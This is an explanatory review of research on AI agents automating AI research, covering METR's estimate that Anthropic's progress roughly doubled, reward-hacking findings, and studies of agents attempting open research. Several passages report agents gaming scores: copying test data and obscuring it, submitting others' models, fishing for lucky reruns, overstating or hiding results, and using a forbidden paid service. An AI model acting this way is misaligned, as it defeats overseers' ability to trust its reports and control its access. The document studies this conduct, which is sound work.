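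*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) tested the loop on models for data in tables. After 50 rounds on each of four datasets, at $20 to $50 per dataset, the loop finished slightly behind classical search. In the researchers' method, the agent proposes a range of options once and a classical program explores them. A language model therefore seems most useful for choosing the next experiment when the promising options are not already on a list.

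Other groups have extended the loop. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents with different roles improved three training recipes, and no person chose the trials after the search began. *Athanor* (2026) lets a team of agents work on post-training from a shared record of jobs, results and notes. An agent can start a job and work on something else while it runs, much as researchers do on a lab's cluster.

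### How research tasks become training data

Autoresearch improves a training script but leaves the agent unchanged. Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of score to improve the agent. Du and colleagues, at East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and called it MLExpert.

The team first needed tasks that a computer could score. AI agents selected suitable competitions from a list of 11,649 on Kaggle, downloaded the data, hid some of the answers and wrote a scoring program for each. People reviewed 160 of the resulting tasks and rejected six. The team also added 134 tasks from an existing collection and others based on scientific papers.

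Before reinforcement learning, MLExpert learned by imitating general coding sessions and then 636 research sessions recorded from stronger models. If a stronger model had found a good solution and then made it much worse, the team cut off the end of the session so that MLExpert would not learn to do the same.

The model then made its own attempts. In each one it could analyse the data, write code, run an experiment and revise the code in light of the result. Everything it wrote between one result and the next received the same reward:

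| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions cause an error | −1.0 |
| No such error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid predictions, no medal | −0.4 + T |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 + T |
| Gold medal | 2.0 + T |

T is 0.2 if the predictions beat the previous valid ones, −0.2 if they are worse, and 0 if they are equal or the first. An agent whose code crashes, then works, then improves without winning a medal, and finally wins bronze would receive −1.0, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.2. Leaving out several safeguards, the training program then updates the model as follows:

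new parameters = old parameters + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of what the model wrote

A positive reward makes the model more likely to write similar things in similar situations, and a negative reward makes it less likely to do so. The third experiment in the example still gets a slightly negative reward, so training discourages the choices behind it, though much less than the choices that led to the crash. The method also rewards any mistaken reasoning that happened to come before a good result.

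The base model won medals in 37.9% of the MLE-Bench Lite competitions. General imitation raised this to 47.0%, imitation of research sessions to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning to 72.7%. Imitating stronger models therefore accounted for about 70% of the gain. Frequent rewards seem to have mattered too. When the team tried two methods that are more standard and judge each attempt as a whole, the medal rate fell below the 62.1% from imitation alone.

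Some of what MLExpert learned carried over to other work. Du and colleagues asked it to improve the program around a small language model that solves competition mathematics problems. On problems from years that MLExpert had not used, its version got 43.7% right, compared with 23.3% for the base model's.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, started with the same Qwen model but used many more tasks (5,758). It trained the model on four operations: drafting a program, improving it, debugging it and combining two programs. The medal rate rose from 39.4% to 60.6%, and an enhanced search procedure raised it to 71.2%. The developers promised to release the tasks, code and trained model, which would let outside groups build on them.

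A frontier lab could use its own past experiments as tasks in the same way, with stronger models and more chips. That fits Paleka's account, but the published systems show only that the method works, not which tasks the labs use.

### Quick scores and flawed scores

Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, so it favours abilities that a computer can test cheaply. One chip running autoresearch produces 12 scores an hour. An experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for a day produces one score, in chip time that would have been enough for 288,000 five-minute runs. Grading can also be expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $832 on a full evaluation of 20 PaperBench tasks.

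Training a model to choose good research questions is even harder, because evidence that an idea was good may take months to appear and depend on many other decisions. Paleka expects labs to try anyway, by applying reinforcement learning to the whole process from idea to result. Work that is hard to check at all needs other training methods.

A computer can score both function calling and competition mathematics immediately, but agents don't necessarily make progress on abilities that are quick to score. In the PostTrainBench results, the leading agent raised small models' scores from 1.5% to 75.9% on function calling, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% on competition mathematics. The models probably needed more than ten hours of training to learn the mathematics.

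Agents also find ways to raise a score without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to look for it and found 23 violations by five agents in one set of runs. Some agents trained directly on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which obscured the copying. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model, then submitted the developer's finished version.

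In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At about the seventh hour, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. Other violations may have been mistakes, since one dataset's "train" section contained the test questions.

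Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average and no violations. The judge gave runs with violations the untrained model's score, so the violations it caught did not raise the averages. An agent trained on a score without such checks would learn to repeat whatever shortcuts raised it.

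Agents can sometimes notice a bad measure. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports that during the automated post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, the system found that its score for its weakest subject no longer showed real improvement and changed what its agents were trying to maximise. This happened in one campaign that nobody has repeated.

### Agents that learn from earlier projects

Human researchers bring lessons from one project to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do the same without further training. Five agents worked through series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each task. In one condition the agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier tasks, and in the other it started afresh.

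The agents that kept their history found good solutions sooner, but they don't seem to have reliably reached better ones by the end. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Most of the comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the small final difference could be chance.

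The evidence is clearer that memory within a project matters. When Chen and colleagues removed AiScientist's system of shared files, its medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite fell by 31.8 percentage points. Much of an agent's ability therefore depends on the software around the language model. This software, which agents can also rewrite, stores the model's notes, controls what information the model receives and selects which attempt to develop.

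In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI tested whether an AI agent can improve a research agent by rewriting its code. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a set of tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code, proposes a rewrite and tests the new version on the same tasks. The system keeps the rewrite only if its solutions score better on data that the research agent has not seen.

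Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

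The first version always built on its best solution so far. The final version kept several approaches going and sometimes developed the best solution in a new direction. It also sent the language model short summaries instead of the full history, which left more of the budget for experiments.

The rate of reward hacking also fell, from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the system had not selected against it. Srikanth and colleagues measured this by asking the agents to write faster kernels, then checking whether the speedups remained when the kernels ran inside real training programs.

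Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but it does not meet AISI's strict definition. People chose the tasks and the grading method, and the language models inside the agents never changed. The process would speed itself up only if each improved agent were also better at finding the next improvement. The researchers tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop. After 50 rounds, the average grade was 0.780 with that agent and 0.782 with the staff's agent. Each agent had only three runs, and the team judged the result inconclusive, noting that a decisive test would have cost too much.

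## The view that AI has already about doubled the pace of progress

The case that automation already makes better models arrive much sooner rests mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI now accounted for most of the speedup. METR said that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised it, and not everyone on its team agreed with the central estimate.

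### What METR examined

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

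The scores of unreleased models were perhaps the most valuable part of the public evidence, because a model can help with research inside a lab long before customers see it, and some models never go on sale. METR knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate, though he concedes that the public models alone allow that reading.

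### How an index measures a change of pace

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by estimating two things at once from a large table of results: how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

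expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program searches for the values that best fit the real scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.1 for three benchmarks of difficulty 130, 150 and 180. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 88%, 50% and 5% on them. A model at 160 should score about 95%, 73% and 12%. The ten-point improvement is clearest on the middle benchmark, but all three contribute to the estimate. When the easy benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between models, harder ones can replace them on the same scale.

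Analysts measure the pace by fitting a straight line to the leading models' index scores over time. The slope is the number of points gained per year. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the new slope at about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. At the new rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it previously made in about 23.

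A doubled slope doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable, because the index has no natural zero and only differences between scores are meaningful. As dprkay notes, a steady rise in the index goes with exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete. If that length had been doubling every six months, a doubled slope would make it double every three.

The 1.9 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

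Those assumptions matter most when models score near the top of a test, where the curve is almost flat. In the invented example, a rise from 50% to 52% adds less than one index point, while a rise from 95% to 97% adds about five. At 29 points a year, five points is about two months of progress, and a handful of faulty questions could produce a difference that size. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models, which determine the later slope, are the hardest to place on the index.

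The benchmark analysis alone can't rule out a figure of 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement of about two also draws on evidence it could not publish.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic is making two years' progress in one year, and AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

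METR reached this figure partly by ruling out another explanation. Models also improve when a lab trains them with more compute, but Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, so the old slope includes the effect of steady compute growth. Compute could explain the steeper line only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's compute data and is confident that this did not happen.

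That leaves better methods, which may come from AI, from more or better researchers, or from more experiments. One researcher told METR that the team used to leave some ideas untested because coding each one could take a day or two, but that it now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI contributed, and METR said it lacked decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

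In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. People answered without much deliberation, and a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

The strongest challenge to the 80% share credited to AI concerns experiment compute, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when a lab's researchers become more productive, the lab has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would go untested. Once Tadepalli allows for this added compute, AI's share falls below 50%.

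His argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, so confirming it would require the company's actual figures for experiment compute. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused the gains from those chips, and whether to count them as AI's contribution is a question of definition. The distinction between gains from chips and gains from AI labour still matters for policy, because a limit on experiment compute would slow progress more if chips were producing most of the acceleration.

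*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

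The conclusions can still be right despite the redactions. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers where a finding depended on hidden evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. An outside analyst with the same data might have settled on a different number.

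Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. It disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

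As part of its assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped the check midway. The assessment therefore can't show whether safety research sped up along with everything else.

### Tests with clear answers

Benchmarks only cover tasks that someone can specify and grade, which leaves out much research. For this reason, METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out this qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

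Training may also have fitted recent models more closely to the tests, which would raise their scores more than their ability to do other work. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high.

Records of real work give some reason to doubt this view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should manage, according to their index scores, with the length they manage inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

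A large gap doesn't by itself contradict METR's finding. If the tasks models can do at work were always a thirty-third as long as the index predicts, that length would still grow at the predicted rate. But Naam also finds that task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict, which suggests that part of the benchmark progress isn't carrying over to work. OpenAI's figures can't be used to estimate the size of that part at Anthropic, because the companies differ and OpenAI's mix of tasks was changing.

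METR's tests of individual models show a similar unevenness. After evaluating Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) judged it substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based largely on its performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

A partial reply is that AI can speed up research without being good at everything, because agents can take over coding and debugging while people make the remaining judgements. But the benchmark scores measure the models that this research produces, and higher scores on gradable tasks don't prove that those models have improved as much at choosing what to study next.

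### Other companies and other causes

When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too steep. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation counts against the figure of 1.9.

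Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also comparatively slow. A company that lags and then catches up will show an acceleration even if the industry keeps a steady pace. METR's assessment is therefore much stronger evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic than across AI as a whole. No outside group has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI.

The choice of tests may explain some differences between indexes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's most closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. This focus makes Anthropic's index a good early indicator of AI's help with research but a poorer measure of general progress.

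Capabilities can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI fitted different curves to past results on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which people had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the pace for a year or more even if researchers work no faster.

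METR accepts that something similar may have happened at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later. METR then has to explain why the faster pace continued after those other factors had taken effect. A single breakthrough or an unusually large model would raise scores once, and they should then rise at the old rate from the higher level. The newest unreleased models stayed on the steeper trend, which made a lasting change more plausible.

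Progress could have both jumped at Mythos and sped up afterwards. When dprkay refitted the graph to allow for both, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put Mythos to use, raised this to 1.69. These fits use few models with large error bars, and dprkay admits that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. Still, they suggest how the acceleration might have been nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026 and have approached two only recently.

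### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic has set a threshold at 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lists levels of AI capability at which the company should reassess its safeguards. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 counts progress as dramatically accelerated by AI when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the automation of research must be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

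In May, METR (2026) said Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR said that a staff survey central to the argument provided little evidence, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed an updated threshold for automated research. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

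The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

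METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again rated the risk from automated research as low. It described the model's acceleration of internal research as "in line with current trends", which is little reassurance if the trend itself has become steeper.

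By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Based on METR's published findings, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this decision, citing METR's estimate of 1.9 and its upper range of about three.

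The policy's wording can support both positions. METR compared the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch 20% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be an acceleration of only 1.67 times by the policy's. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy covers overall capabilities. But the policy counts what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so a company that sees its pace nearly doubled and still rising would have a hard time arguing that it expects to stay below the threshold.

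The second condition is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR's 80% would comfortably meet it. It is less clear whether Tadepalli's estimate would, because experiment compute would then explain at least as much of the change as AI does.

### What a doubled pace implies for the next year

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, partly because doubling overall progress should require much more research labour, which she estimates very roughly at ten times as much. She also argues that better models could speed up research further, and that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

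Mowshowitz had already expected a result like this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and a later estimate based on the same index was about 1.7x. He was more surprised that METR's staff had not expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

Cotra's extrapolation depends on more than a doubled pace. If Anthropic continues at twice the old rate, in the next twelve months it will make as much progress as it used to make in two years. If its pace doubles again at the start of that period, it will make four years' worth. METR's estimate of one change in slope is compatible with either outcome, and the forecasts that might help to distinguish them are redacted.

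How soon the pace rises again depends partly on whether AI can take over more of the work people still do. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

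## The view that AI executes research but cannot yet do it alone

Sceptics of a rapid acceleration accept that AI agents can write research code and run experiments, but doubt that an agent can answer an open research question without a person steering it. Two studies from the second half of 2026 support this view. In each, researchers gave agents a problem from a paper the agents hadn't seen, then compared the agents' results with the paper's.

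### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a machine learning method from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agent had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

The agents had to devise a post-training method, implement it, analyse the results and keep trying until they beat a strong existing method or gave up. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, which is about two weeks on eight chips, and no internet access. Epoch AI then calculated what share of SDPO's gain over the existing method each new method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53 would have achieved 30% of that gain.

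GPT-5.6 Sol was the only agent to improve on the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and a lab could have used the extra time to train longer with the existing method. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement, although it claimed one in its write-up.

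The result covers only one method, SDPO, and the test is demanding because SDPO worked well enough to become a paper. Plenty of human projects with the same budget probably produce nothing as good, so an agent could fail this test and still be as inventive as many researchers. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

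### How repeated runs inflate a score

When the two agents struggled to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores.

The trick works because two runs of the same method rarely score exactly the same. Suppose the existing method scores 50 on average, SDPO scores 60, and an agent's new method has no effect. The agent runs its method five times and gets 49.2, 50.8, 49.9, 51.3 and 48.8, which average 50.0. If the agent reports only the 51.3, the method appears to achieve 13% of SDPO's gain. With twenty runs and the same random variation, the best score would typically be about 51.9, or almost a fifth of the gain.

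A researcher can expose the error by running the chosen method several more times and averaging the new scores, or by giving the old method as many attempts. But the researcher first has to know about the agent's reruns. Fable 5's write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods as more novel than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

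### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to invent the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and then presented as its main innovation a change that contributed little. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result.

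This complicates the view that people supply the ideas and AI carries them out. The models had the idea but couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had. As in PaperBench, an agent has to find by experiment whatever the paper leaves out, and Fable 5.1 seems to have stopped experimenting too soon.

InnovationEval's published results do not cover Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon or the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. In October, Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's capability index, and Argon tied with Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The November models then took the top two places. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that abilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder to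 measure. InnovationEval's scores may therefore understate what the best models can do.

Epoch AI has tested the newer models on its own office work, which includes designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results suggest that the newest models still need supervision on ordinary research tasks, though such tasks differ from inventing a training method.

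### Two open research questions

InnovationEval gave the agents a score to improve, but much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on that kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

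One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the tabular data given to a model has changed in kind, which can make the model's predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits, its own computer and full access to the web. Each agent could also start other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

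The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that made it hard to tell what the agents had done. Before the experiments, twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

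The engineering went much better than the coauthors had expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Instead the agents repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

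The problems began after the first experiments gave disappointing results. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but after five hours it got some basic positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The detector agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and spent the rest of its time arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of six approaches does not show that all others would fail.

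More resources would probably not have saved these papers, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case labs could use AI reviews as a training signal. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well here, because both papers were bad.

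The team repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software to see whether a different model and setup would do better. Sol did improve by finding real-world data to test on, but it still made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test the most promising one at a larger scale.

Two questions and a handful of runs can't show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team released the reviews, and the logs and papers it could make public, so that others could judge the work.

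The agents may also have been weaker than the best available. Kirgis and colleagues did not use Fable 5 for the main experiments because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI used the same restricted version, those limits may help explain Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

If agents can't do research alone, their value depends on how much faster they make the people who use them. The easiest way to find out is to ask those people, as Anthropic did in its staff polls. Sceptics distrust the answers largely because of a 2025 METR trial.

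Between February and June of that year, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. It applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their code well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, assumed that the effect would vary between repeated trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, other trials might have found anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. The gap between the effect the developers believed AI had and the measured effect is harder to dismiss,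 because both concern the same people and tasks.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025, using ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably underestimates of the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason.

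Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 85. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will measure no speed-up. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

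METR (2026) then studied self-reports directly, surveying 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asking separately about speed and about the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference arises partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours on a project without AI and one hour having AI build a chart tool that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 59 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher appears to be about 1.5 times as fast, even if the tool hardly matters to the project.

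Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions. It found public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may be better calibrated or overcorrecting.

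Anthropic's surveys have had the same weaknesses and smaller samples. According to METR, the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and a later poll about Claude Mythos had 130. In a group of 19, one person's answer moves the result by more than five percentage points. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would lead to the problem of the chart tool.

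Anthropic used one of these surveys in its February 2026 risk report to support its argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. A poor survey can mislead in either direction. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their tools, whereas the danger here was that staff might underestimate the model.

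METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured speedup without relying on self-reports or hand-picked tasks. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This pilot compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The task also had a clear score, and agents do best on tasks of that kind.

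### Acceleration while people still choose the ideas

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that most of their evidence is right, but labs don't need an agent that can work alone for six days, because people can check on it. A supervisor who read the personas agent's notes after five hours could have told it to try the other two methods. The agents had reasonable hypotheses and working code but lacked good judgement at a few points in the project.

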